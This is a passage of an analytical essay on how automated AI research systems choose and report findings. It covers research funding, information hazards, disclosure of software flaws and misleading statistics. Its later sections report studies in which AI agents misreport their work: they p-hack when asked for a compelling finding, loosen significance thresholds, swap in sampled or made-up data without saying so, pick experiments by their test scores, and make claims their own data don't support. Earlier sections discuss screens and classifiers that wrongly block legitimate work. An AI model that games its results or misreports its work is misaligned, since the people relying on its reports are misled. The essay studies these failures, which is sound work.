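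The main cause was the market. Reiss and Kitcher use an estimate that a new drug cost about $800 million to develop, and treat a disease as neglected if its sufferers can't pay that much between them. If 10 million people have a disease, each would have to pay $80. (The paper gives $800, an arithmetical slip.) That is still far too much for many people who live on less than $2 a day. In the invented example, B would meet this threshold and A would fall far short, although A would save ten times as many years of life. Cheaper automated research could lower the cost of developing a drug to what the sufferers of some neglected diseases can pay between them, but only if it also reduces the cost of testing drugs in patients.

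Reiss and Kitcher propose a fair-share principle, under which each disease gets a share of research money equal to its share of the suffering, provided the diseases are about equally tractable. For 2001, that would have raised the budget for HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria from $1.4 billion to about $12 billion.

The proviso matters because burden measures how much people suffer, not how much research could help. Reiss and Kitcher accept that many of the deaths could have been prevented with existing vaccines, clean water and drained swamps. Some of the missing money should therefore have gone to delivering these measures instead of to research, although research can also adapt a vaccine to places without refrigerators. Spending the same amount per DALY on every disease would probably be a mistake, but it is hard to believe that malaria was sixteen times less tractable than diabetes.

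### Whether anyone can know what ideal deliberators would choose

Kitcher offers the fair-share principle as proof that well-ordered science can guide policy, since he thinks ideal deliberators would adopt it. Larroulet Philippi (2019), in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, replies that nobody can know this, because Kitcher's description of the deliberators doesn't settle which principle they would pick. They might prefer to help the worst-off first. They might put equal effort into every disease, however hard it is to treat, because patients don't choose what they suffer from. Or they might spend more on the diseases that are harder to treat, so that everyone has a similar chance of a cure.

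Comparing fields is even harder. Suffering might serve as a common measure within medicine, but it can't rank research on kidney disease against cosmology. Magnus reaches a similar conclusion about curiosity and argues that the ideal deliberation would produce no precise agenda for basic research.

Larroulet Philippi compares Kitcher's task with that of John Rawls, who asked which principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Rawls made this as easy as he could by removing the differences between the choosers and giving them a short list of options, and philosophers still argue about whether his answer is right. But Kitcher's deliberators keep all their differences, speak for people not yet born, and must produce a complete list of projects with a budget for each.

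Earlier critics had called the ideal impractical, and Kitcher replied that they were confusing a destination with the means of getting there. Without a destination, he wrote, reforms would be "leaps in the dark". This doesn't answer Larroulet Philippi, who objects that nobody can locate the destination. Reformers also don't always need one. Amartya Sen pointed out that people can recognise less discrimination as an improvement without knowing what a perfectly just society looks like.

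Larroulet Philippi is right about the details, which a developer needs, because no one can derive a value of v from an imagined conversation. But the ideal still has some use in extreme cases. The rival principles imply different amounts of funding for malaria research, yet it is hard to find one that would justify spending $6.20 per lost year on malaria and $102 on diabetes. In *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, Keren (2013) rejects the ideal but also thinks that no plausible form of egalitarianism would permit the neglect of poor people's diseases.

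Keren objects that the usual arguments for democracy support only real democracy. Some philosophers value voting because taking part improves citizens, others because they think large groups tend to choose good policies. But an imagined vote doesn't improve citizens, and we are bad at predicting its result.

This should also discourage developers from asking a language model to play a thousand deliberators and report how they voted. The model would produce an answer, but there would be no true result to check it against, and no one affected would have had a say. The members of a real citizens' panel can object, though Larroulet Philippi doubts that such panels could predict what ideal deliberators would decide, because no panel can represent every interest or make its members devoted to each other's wishes.

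### Letting people set the values and machines pursue them

Khosrowi raises four difficulties with one possible solution, in which people choose v and the system does the rest.

People often discover their values during research. Computer scientists learned to worry about several kinds of algorithmic bias only as machine learning advanced. Suppose people value a healthy year at $20,000, so the system picks question A. Six months later it finds that the most promising treatment works but leaves some patients infertile. The chosen v doesn't cover infertility. The system can stop and ask, but someone has to decide in advance what counts as a reason to stop.

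The system's predictions can also look purely factual but contain values that nobody chose, and these can undo a choice people thought they had made. Its estimate that A has a 10% chance of success may come from a model trained on published papers. Reiss and Kitcher cite a study which found that many tropical diseases had only about a fifth as many papers as other diseases with the same burden, so A could look unpromising simply because few people have worked on it. If the model put the chance at 5%, the healthy year would have to be worth about $32,900, not $12,200, for A to come out ahead.

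Institutions may not be able to enforce the division. A hospital that wants publications and grants has a strong incentive to accept the system's first list and skip the discussion of values. This may be the most serious difficulty, because better software won't remove it. A funder could insist on seeing the chosen values before paying for a run, but it couldn't make anyone think hard about them.

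Finally, Khosrowi says that existing systems don't represent values explicitly or let users ask for recommendations that depend on them. He allows one partial exception, Google's AI co-scientist, which accepts detailed descriptions of a research problem. Even there, several AI agents criticise and rank ideas among themselves over many rounds, and other values could enter without the user noticing. The lack of explicit values is the easiest of the four problems to fix in simple cases, since adding v to a score takes one line of code, but it is much harder to fix for values that people can't express as a number.

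Together, these difficulties are a reason to keep reviewing the values after they are set. The machine may still be worth using, because it could compare thousands of questions far more consistently than a committee.

Khosrowi also mentions a more principled view, which holds that a discovery is significant only if people played the right part in deciding that it is. A machine then couldn't take over the decision even if it predicted people's values perfectly. Khosrowi doesn't take a side, but the view has some appeal, since even an accurate election forecast isn't a reason to cancel the vote.

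### Users, developers, funders and public bodies

In practice, several groups are in a position to set v, and they would probably set it differently.

| Who decides | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Users, such as the hospital's doctors | They know their patients and will act on the findings | They overlook diseases their hospital never sees |
| Developers | One change reaches every user | Their commercial interests become everyone's default |
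| Funders | They can pay for the trials that follow | Companies need a paying market |
| Public bodies | They answer to citizens and can compare fields | They are slow, and may produce vague lists |

Users are the natural people to choose small questions. The hospital's doctors can check, without a national debate, whether one ward gives drug A at the wrong dose. But if only the hospitals that can afford a system choose its questions, malaria will probably be neglected again.

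Developers influence what counts as important even if they don't want to. When a user types "find something important in these data", the model's training and instructions determine what "important" means. King warns that AI scientists could concentrate scientific power. This would happen if a handful of companies chose the defaults for most of the world's automated research. Those companies could reduce the problem by publishing the defaults and letting users change them.

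Funders currently have the most power over what gets researched. Private sources paid for about 55% of the $125.8 billion spent worldwide on health research in 2003, according to Reiss and Kitcher, and most of the drug industry's spending had to follow the market. Governments and charities can pay for questions the market neglects, but someone still has to decide that they should.

That leaves public bodies. For research that taxpayers fund, they could decide how much a year of healthy life is worth, or how much extra weight to give the poorest patients, and leave scientists and their systems to find the questions that score well under those weights. The Royal Society's unhappy experience in 1945 is a reasonable argument against relying on public bodies, but its committees had the particularly hard job of guessing which subjects would prove fruitful. Setting weights doesn't require predicting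 discoveries, so Polanyi's objection to it is much weaker.

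## True findings that are dangerous

A public body could set sensible weights and still get a finding that does more harm than good once it spreads. Suppose the hospital system discovers that two common medicines are fatal when taken together, and that routine tests miss the cause of death. Doctors need to know immediately because some of their patients may be taking both, but a poisoner could use the same information.

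Nearly every objective discussed so far would rank this finding near the top. It is true, overturns what doctors believed, would interest specialists, and could save lives. The fact that someone could also use it to kill doesn't lower any of those scores. Krenn and Champion worry about larger accidents, such as an artificial scientist stumbling on a biological weapon that is easy to reproduce or an algorithm that breaks modern encryption. A fast way to factor large numbers would delight mathematicians, but it would also expose much of the world's private communication.

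### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Better checking reduces the harm from false information, but it makes an information hazard worse, because a recipe for something harmful is more dangerous if it works.

Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can be hazardous. A general idea can also be hazardous even without details, because learning that something is possible may lead a capable group to try it. Bostrom adds that drawing attention to facts that are already public can be risky too. Someone who wants to do harm has many options and doesn't know which would work best, so pointing out the most potent ones saves them a long search.

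This attention hazard is probably the most important one for research objectives, because research systems search many options and put the best few at the top. If a system ranks diseases by how badly the world needs a vaccine against them, the top of its list also shows an attacker where defences are weakest. The list could be hazardous even if every fact in it came from a published paper.

How dangerous a finding is depends heavily on who gains more from it. Bostrom gives the example of a weapon that destroys electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. The United States might be wise not to develop such a weapon aggressively, because it relies on electronics more than its adversaries do. The hospital's finding is more favourable to defenders, since pharmacists could within days stop dispensing the two medicines together, and laboratories could add a test. Bostrom catalogues harms without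 weighing them against benefits, so his catalogue isn't enough to decide which findings to withhold.

### A penalty turned into a reward

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an exercise that a small American drug company ran for a security conference. The company's program for designing candidate medicines normally lowered a molecule's score when it predicted that the molecule would be toxic. The researchers made it raise the score instead. In under six hours, the program listed about 40,000 molecules that met its threshold, including known chemical warfare agents.

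Nobody made any of the molecules, and many of the predictions may have been wrong. But the exercise showed that a small change can turn a safe objective into a dangerous one. A program needs a good model of toxicity to penalise it, and that model is just as useful to someone who wants poisons. Deleting the model wouldn't help, because drug companies need it to keep poisons out of medicines. A general research system with a harm penalty would have the same weakness, and its owner would have to guard it more carefully as it got better at identifying dangerous findings.

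### Software flaws found faster than people can fix them

The best data on dangerous findings come from software security. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which the company and its partners use its Mythos models to find vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers can exploit. Software maintainers, who are often volunteers, need to know about a flaw to patch it, but an attacker who learns of it can exploit it until people install the patch.

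Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of the flaws its models find in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, preserves some of the May figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

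Between those dates, reported flaws grew by about 21 a day and patched flaws by about 3. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if new reports stopped. This is a rough estimate, partly because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company removed many duplicates from the November totals, so reports may have grown faster than the table shows.

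VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower number of fixes, 217. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. The larger figure is fairer but still only 12% of the reports.

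These figures show that the danger comes before the benefit. A flaw can be exploited as soon as someone finds it, but it isn't fixed until people have confirmed it, reported it, written a patch and installed it. Finding flaws used to be the slow step, so few were waiting to be dealt with. Now outside security firms have reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates. They confirmed 6,009, and Anthropic has reported 1,862 of those to maintainers. The other confirmed flaws include duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, but also real ones that nobody has had time to report.

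False alarms also take up maintainers' scarce time. The firms confirmed 94% of what they reviewed, but Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports straight to maintainers without that check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer tool curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received and concluded that 19 weren't vulnerabilities (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Claude also seems to overrate the severity of its findings. In an analysis that Cornelißen cites, it rated 91.5% of flaws critical or high, while maintainers put 51.3% in those categories.

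AI hasn't yet sped up the repair of software flaws as much as their discovery. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six difficult flaws. The models seldom closed every route of attack without changing how the software behaved. Newer models may well do better.

Repair goes much faster when the people who look for flaws can also fix them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that users of the company's security tool, mostly businesses working on their own code, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Cornelißen runs a small search of open-source projects that checks every flaw before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. This suggests scoring a research system by flaws repaired instead of flaws found. Adding to a pile of 4,458 reports would then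 not raise the system's score, but writing a good patch could.

It is less clear how much harm the backlog has done. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, but this doesn't show whether most of the flaws are of little use to attackers or keeping the details private has worked. Across all software, *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the public catalogue gained over 100,000 flaws by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The share that attackers exploit stayed at about 1.4%, which implies that the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled. Google's researchers, cited in *Google* (Greig, 2026), evidently count exploitation more strictly. They found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025.

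### Subtracting expected harm

The most obvious way to make an objective allow for danger is to subtract the expected harm from a finding's score:

score = B − pH

A finding's score is its benefit minus its expected harm, which is the size of the possible harm times its probability. Suppose a finding has a benefit of 100 and a 1% chance of causing a harm of 20,000. The expected harm is 200, so the score is −100 and the system should withhold the finding. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected harm is 20, so the score is +80 and the system should publish.

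The decision changes at a probability of 0.5%, and nobody can estimate the risk of a rare disaster that precisely. Even a long record of safe releases would help very little. If each release carried a 1% risk, there would still be a 37% chance of 100 releases without a disaster. If the risk were 0.1%, the chance would be 90%. So 100 safe releases would be only weak evidence for the lower figure, and collecting it would mean taking the risk 100 times.

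Searching through many findings makes this worse. A system might assess 1,000 findings like the one above, each with a true risk of 1%, and estimate the risk correctly for 950 but put it at 0.1% for the other 50. It would then publish only those 50, expecting a total gain of 4,000, when the true expected result is a loss of 5,000. Any system that publishes whatever scores well will tend to select the findings whose dangers it has underestimated.

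Subtraction works better for common harms for which there is good data, such as a drug's side effects. For rare catastrophes, a developer could use the highest plausible value of p instead of the best guess. This is a sensible precaution, but it would hold back a lot of harmless work.

### Kitcher's limit on free inquiry

Developers could instead forbid certain classes of research. No one would have to estimate p for each finding, and the system couldn't evade the rule with an optimistic estimate. A prohibition also covers dangers that arise during the research. King warns that AI scientists could connect reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions, and withholding a paper doesn't help if something has already escaped from the laboratory.

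Many scientists object in principle to such limits on research, often citing John Stuart Mill's defence of free expression. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, Kitcher replies that Mill valued free debate mainly because it helps people decide how to live. If some research makes that harder for people who are already badly off, Mill's own reasons count against doing it.

The argument is narrower than it first appears, because it concerns weak evidence that people believe too readily, not proven truths. Suppose the hospital system tests whether patients from a disadvantaged minority are naturally worse at following the strict routine after a transplant. Kitcher's conditions would be roughly these:

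- The evidence will probably be indecisive, so a careful reader would put the probability near 0.5.
- Many people already half believe the claim, so they will treat the same evidence as near proof.
- If they believe it, doctors will offer these patients fewer transplants.
- If the evidence points the other way, almost nothing will improve.

These patients can lose from the study but can't gain from it, so its expected value to them is negative. Kitcher concludes that researchers should not do the study.

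A system that rewards surprise might favour this kind of study. A language model will probably rate the claim about transplant patients as false beforehand, so a noisy result supporting the claim would count as a large change of belief.

One objection is that the opponents of Galileo and Darwin could have used the same argument. Kitcher answers that Galileo and Darwin contradicted what nearly everyone believed, so people were biased against their conclusions. Claims that some groups are naturally inferior contradict what people say in public but match what many suspect in private. This is a good reply, but Kitcher is less convincing on the worry that a few exceptions would gradually erode free inquiry. The proposed safeguard is to abandon research only when the harm is clear, but the people who judge whether it is clear have biases too.

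*Two Millian Arguments* suggests that Helen Longino's account of science, which treats free critical dialogue as the foundation of knowledge, could deal with the problem without restricting anyone. That would be preferable if the criticism arrived in time, but Kitcher doubts that it does, because books defending natural inequality usually outsell the replies.

### What prohibitions get wrong

Even Kitcher opposes a legal ban on the research he criticises, because people would assume that officials were hiding an unpleasant truth, and those who broke the ban could pose as heirs of Galileo. He expects that withdrawing public money would work no better. Bostrom notes that clumsy suppression often backfires. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir, became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. If a hospital quietly told its system to skip certain questions and a journalist found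 the instruction, readers would also assume that the hospital was hiding an unpleasant truth. Publishing the rule with the reasons for it would be safer.

The case for prohibition is stronger in biology, because a pathogen can kill people whatever they believe about it. In May 2025 a US executive order paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes pathogens more harmful or easier to spread, until officials had written a new policy. The definition covers work that could make a pathogen resistant to treatment. Rules like this are hard to word, because a broad ban could also block research into how infections become resistant, which doctors need in order to choose drugs that still work.

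Developers can also screen individual requests and experiments. *SafeScientist* (Zhu et al., 2025) presents an AI scientist that checks for danger at several stages, from the user's first request to the finished paper. It reports a 35% improvement in safety over earlier systems on 240 risky tasks in six scientific fields, with no loss of scientific quality.

Screening will wrongly block a lot of work even if it is fairly accurate, because dangerous projects are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 projects are dangerous, and a screen blocks 90% of those and 2% of the harmless ones. It blocks 9 dangerous projects and about 200 harmless ones. Most of the harmless ones will come from people who study infections and poisons, including those working on vaccines and antidotes.

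Averages can hide how much safeguards obstruct legitimate research. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic's misuse filters, which focused on weapons such as chemical ones, increased refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points. But most ordinary requests have nothing to do with chemistry or biology, so the increase for a toxicologist could be much larger. Anthropic tacitly admits that its cybersecurity safeguards get in the way of legitimate work, since its Cyber Verification Program lets approved security professionals work without some of them.

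Prohibitions are also easy to abuse. A hospital could decide that studying its own surgical deaths would harm public confidence, and classify the subject as dangerous. The list of forbidden topics should therefore be short, and someone the research couldn't embarrass should control it.

### Doing the research but restricting publication

Software security has the most experience with a third approach, in which researchers look for dangerous facts but delay publishing them. By convention, someone who finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately and publishes 90 days after the discovery or about 45 days after a patch, whichever comes first. The delay gives defenders time to respond before the flaw is public, and the deadline gives them a reason to act promptly.

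Outsiders can't easily check a secret finding, which is one reason VulnCheck wondered whether Project Glasswing was mainly marketing. For the minority of findings that it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic partly solves this by publishing a hash of each one, which is a short code calculated from the finding's full description. Nobody can work out the flaw from the code, but when Anthropic releases the description, anyone can confirm that it matches. Automated research systems in any field could use hashes to prove that they had made a discovery without revealing it, though a hash wouldn't show that the discovery was correct or worth having.

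Restricted publication works only if defenders can keep up. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. According to Cornelißen, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public since late October, because there are too many to handle privately. Publishing a patch is also risky. Greig reports that attackers are getting better at using AI to identify flaws from patches and exploit those flaws on computers that haven't been updated.

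VulnCheck notes that several researchers often report the same AI-discovered flaw, which suggests that withholding a finding also keeps it secret only temporarily. In software, 90 days may be enough to write a patch. A new pathogen may have no equivalent of a patch, and a vaccine could take years to develop and distribute. Publishing after 90 days would then be reckless, so researchers might have to withhold the finding indefinitely.

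Developers can also restrict the tool instead of the finding. When Anthropic began Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 partners access to its strongest model and withheld the model from the public. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that by October 2026 the company had reorganised this access into three tiers. Tiers suit research with both good and bad uses, since a vaccine laboratory can get permissions that a stranger can't. But they give one company a lot of power over who can defend themselves, and a small hospital may have to wait for access.

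### When many people hold the same secret

Suppose ten laboratories independently make the same dangerous discovery. Each decides for itself whether to publish, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging the finding safe. The chance that all ten withhold it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one publishes. With 50 laboratories, that chance rises to about 92%. The most optimistic laboratory in effect decides for all of them, because one publication is enough to release the finding. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

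This problem gets worse as capable systems spread. Anthropic predicted in May 2026 that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. If all the laboratories rely on the same model, they will tend to make the same mistakes. The chance of a release then falls back towards 5%, though nobody is likely to object when that model is wrong.

A better solution is for laboratories to agree not to decide alone whether to publish. If publication required two of the ten laboratories to approve, the chance of a wrongful release would fall from 40% to about 9%, and if it required three, to about 1%. Letting any one laboratory veto publication would be too strict, because if each had a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless finding, the group would block 40% of harmless findings.

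The laboratories would also need a way to consult one another without spreading the secret. They could give a small review body only as much detail as it needs to judge the danger. That body would soon hold descriptions of the most dangerous discoveries, which would make it an obvious target for thieves.

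## True results reported misleadingly

Research reports can leave readers with false beliefs even if every sentence is true, because of what they omit. A laboratory can often justify keeping a dangerous discovery secret, but the omissions in ordinary reports are usually harder to justify.

### How true sentences mislead

Suppose drug A has no effect on kidneys, but the hospital system reports that patients over 70 who take it have significantly lower kidney function (p = 0.03). The p-value means that if the drug made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 3% of the time. The report may describe the analysis perfectly and still mislead the doctors, for any of these reasons:

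- The system ran 500 tests and reported only those that passed the 5% threshold, as about 25 would (500 × 0.05) even if every hypothesis were false.
- The system had already looked for the same effect in two other groups of patients, found nothing, and left those attempts out.
- The system chose its measure after seeing the results. Five measures of kidney function and four definitions of "old" make 20 possible tests. If the tests are independent, the chance that none passes is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance that at least one does is 64%.
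- The gap is too small to affect anyone's health, but doctors take "significant" to mean important.

In practice, some of the hypotheses will be true. Suppose 20 of the 500 are, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The system will find about 16 real effects and 24 false ones (480 × 0.05), so 60% of its findings will be wrong. The doctors could protect themselves by ignoring any p-value above 0.05/500, or 0.0001, which keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%. But they can do this only if the report includes the number of tests.

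Even an accurate count of the tests run can understate how much a system searched. A system might plot the data, notice which definition of "old" gives the widest gap, run a single test using that definition, and truthfully report that it ran only one.

### Agents asked for a compelling finding

Coding agents, which write and run their own analyses, readily search in this way. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) simulated trials of an imaginary employment programme. Each trial had 2,000 participants and 18 outcomes (nine measures, such as earnings and self-rated health, at 6 and 12 months), and the programme affected none of the outcomes. The agents were asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%.

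If the outcomes were independent, testing each one once would produce at least one significant result about 60% of the time, so Luna must often have tried different subgroups or statistical models too. The tests themselves were sound. In a companion experiment, the researchers took analyses that agents had chosen and ran them on thousands of new datasets with no effect. Between 4.1% and 5.9% came out significant, about what a 5% threshold should give.

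Agents can't reliably correct for their own search through possible analyses. Some agents adjusted their results for the number of tests, but they decided which tests to count after looking at the data. On a real immigration dataset, Luna tried to limit its search but still chose to report an analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

Gunsilius and colleagues' solution relies on the fact that researchers can reset an agent and run it again, which they can't do with a person. They rerun it many times on small random samples of the data. In some samples the original analysis gives a p-value at least as low as the one reported, and in the rest it doesn't. If the agent picks that analysis at a rate a₁ in the favourable samples and a₀ in the others, the corrected value is

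p a₁ / [p a₁ + (1 − p) a₀]

If the two rates are equal, the results didn't influence the choice and p stays the same. If p is 0.01 and the rates are close to Luna's averages (a₁ = 10% and a₀ = 0.3%), the corrected value is about 0.25, so the compelling finding is no longer significant.

With 640 reruns for each analysis, the correction cut Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%. But when the researchers gave the programme a modest effect on employment, the corrected test detected it 49.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a test planned in advance. In the trials with no effect, Luna never chose 19 of the 99 analyses again, so there was nothing to estimate for them. The hospital would often have this problem, because a system given a very open request has many analyses to choose from.

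Agents can also select results that fit an opinion they have been given. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave pairs of agents the same data and question but opposite opinions, each stated in a short paragraph, and told every agent to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and reported one. When the question was whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, the gap between the two sides' estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. A smaller gap remained after Miao et al. scrambled the data to remove any real relationship.

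An AI reviewer passed 137 of 160 such reports, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40. Even a careful reviewer could have passed them, because reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis, much as a reader of a published paper would. A defensible analysis picked from 100 looks the same as one planned from the start. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so almost anyone could afford to run several and publish the one they liked.

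Miao and colleagues propose reporting an m-value, the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme. They estimate it by having agents run and log many analyses. In the immigration study with human analysts, 13.5% of the reported results fell in the most extreme 5% of the range. A low m-value is a useful warning sign, but an unusual analysis can also be the best one, and the m-value depends on which analyses the agents run.

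An agent asked to favor a hypothesis may slant its verdict rather than its analysis. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told two agents to look for the defensible result that best matched a hypothesis. The share of estimates significantly below zero rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, and chance could explain both changes. But the first agent changed its verdicts, which a reader who checked only the estimates would have missed. In one run, it loosened its significance threshold so that it could use a result with p = 0.10.

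### Four tests of AI scientists

Complete research systems have more chances to be selective, because they also choose datasets and decide which experiments to write up. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two of them, Agent Laboratory and version 2 of the AI Scientist. The systems had to build programs that learn a hidden rule about rows of coloured shapes, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red". The researchers invented the task so that the language models couldn't have seen it in training.

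Luo and colleagues first tested whether the systems would choose easy datasets. They made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless names, shuffled them, and asked the systems to pick four. When the AI Scientist could see the best previous score on each dataset, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest fifth, compared with 18.0% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82.4% of runs, whatever they were, which is a poor way to choose but doesn't make the results look better than they are.

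The second test checked for data leakage, which happens when a program learns from data set aside for its final test. Luo and colleagues gave wrong labels to 20 or 30% of the test examples, so a program that hadn't learned from them could score only about 80 or 70%. Neither system used the test data for learning. But in 5 of 20 runs, the AI Scientist replaced the dataset with a sample of it or with data it had made up, and in 4 of those runs it reported accuracies between 97% and 100%. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs. Its papers didn't mention the change, and the AI Scientist's papers sometimes didn't either. The accuracy figures may have been correct for the data the systems used, but a reader would assume they referred to the original dataset.

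For the third test, the researchers defined two equally good measures of accuracy and added errors that lowered one more than the other. Neither system consistently reported the more flattering measure. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions mentioned first, and the AI Scientist sometimes used its own measures instead.

The fourth test produced the clearest evidence of selective reporting. Researchers normally choose between versions of a program by their scores on training and validation data, and look at the test data only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues gave each system's scoring step five finished experiments that ranked in the same order on all three sets of data. They then reversed the order of the test scores and changed nothing else. A system that ignored the test scores, as it should, would have chosen the same experiment both times.

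| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist, original scores | AI Scientist, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist chose the worst experiment almost half the time because that experiment's test score looked best. Nobody had told it to be selective, but its developers had let the scoring step see the test results. Picking the highest of several noisy scores exaggerates how good the winner is.

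Luo and colleagues then checked whether an AI auditor could detect these failures. For each kind, they collected 200 research projects, half of them flawed. The auditor was right 51.4% of the time when given only the paper, hardly better than chance, and 74.0% of the time when also given the experiment logs and code. Accuracy improved most for data leakage, from 45.5% to 80.0%, because the code shows directly which data a program learned from.

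This is a good reason to accept their recommendation that journals require logs and code, but the auditor wasn't accurate enough to make decisions alone. Even with all the material, it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If 100 of 1,000 submitted papers were flawed, it would catch about 78 of them and wrongly flag 270 others. The auditor was a small model from May 2025, so newer ones would probably do better. The researchers had planted some of the flaws and edited the logs to match, and natural flaws may be harder to find.

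### Claims that go beyond the evidence

Logs also make it possible to check whether a system's conclusions follow from its own work. In the audit of Kosmos's reports, scientists tried to confirm each of the 102 statements by analysing the data themselves or searching the literature. They didn't see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so they were less likely to repeat its mistakes. Overall, Mitchener and colleagues report, 79.4% of the statements were accurate. The number of statements of each type follows from the percentages:

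| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature review | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

With only 19 interpretations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 80%. The low observed rate of 57.9% still matters, because doctors act on interpretations. If errors were independent, a conclusion that needed one statement of each type to be right would hold about 41% of the time (0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579).

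The audit checked statements one at a time, so it couldn't detect selective reporting. A report could score 100% and still leave out every result that contradicted its conclusions. An average Kosmos run includes 166 separate data analyses. Kosmos links every statement in the report to the code or paper behind it, but a reader who follows the links will find only the analyses that the report cites.

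In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared agents' claims with the agents' own experiments. They asked an agent to run experiments in simulated worlds with altered laws of physics and work out the laws. In 25.1% of 243 runs, the agent made a grounding error, which is a claim that its own data don't support, for example because it misread a result or made one up. In another 15.7%, the agent recognised that evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but didn't change its mind.

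The researchers then made the agent keep a table of its hypotheses and experiments, recording whether each result supported, contradicted or had no bearing on each hypothesis. The agent had to review the whole record before giving a final answer. Grounding errors fell to 19.8% of runs, and failures to revise a belief fell to 9.5%. These rates come from Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, a small model, on one set of problems, so they are weak evidence about the best current systems. The modest improvement is more informative, since it suggests that good record-keeping doesn't stop an agent from misreading the record.

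### A-Lab's 41 novel compounds

A single word can also make a report misleading. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, published by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues in November 2023, described A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that mixes and heats powders, examines the products with X-rays, and adjusts recipes that fail. They reported that in 17 days it had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 that computer calculations had predicted to be stable or nearly so.

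Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none of the compounds was new. Their main objection concerned disorder, in which two elements share positions in a crystal at random, as sodium and potassium do in a mixture of their salts. Each element has its own fixed positions in a predicted crystal, but real crystals are often disordered. They found that about two thirds of A-Lab's successes were probably disordered versions of the predicted compounds, and that chemists already knew those versions.

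A-Lab's novelty check was unlikely to reveal this. It counted a compound as new if the Materials Project, a database of calculated structures, listed it as theoretical, meaning it was missing from the main catalogue of known crystals. The Materials Project contains no disordered compounds, and the catalogue lacks many known ones. "Not in the database" was therefore true but weak evidence of novelty. Leeman and colleagues add that anyone who claims a new material should first try to explain its X-ray pattern using known materials.

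Szymanski and colleagues later published an *Author Correction*, which *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) dates to 2026. The correction explains that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. It also removes one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, leaving 40 successes out of 57 targets. After checking the X-ray patterns by hand, the researchers confirmed 36 of the 40 and judged the other four inconclusive. The amended paper has a more modest title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, and states that partly disordered versions count as successes.

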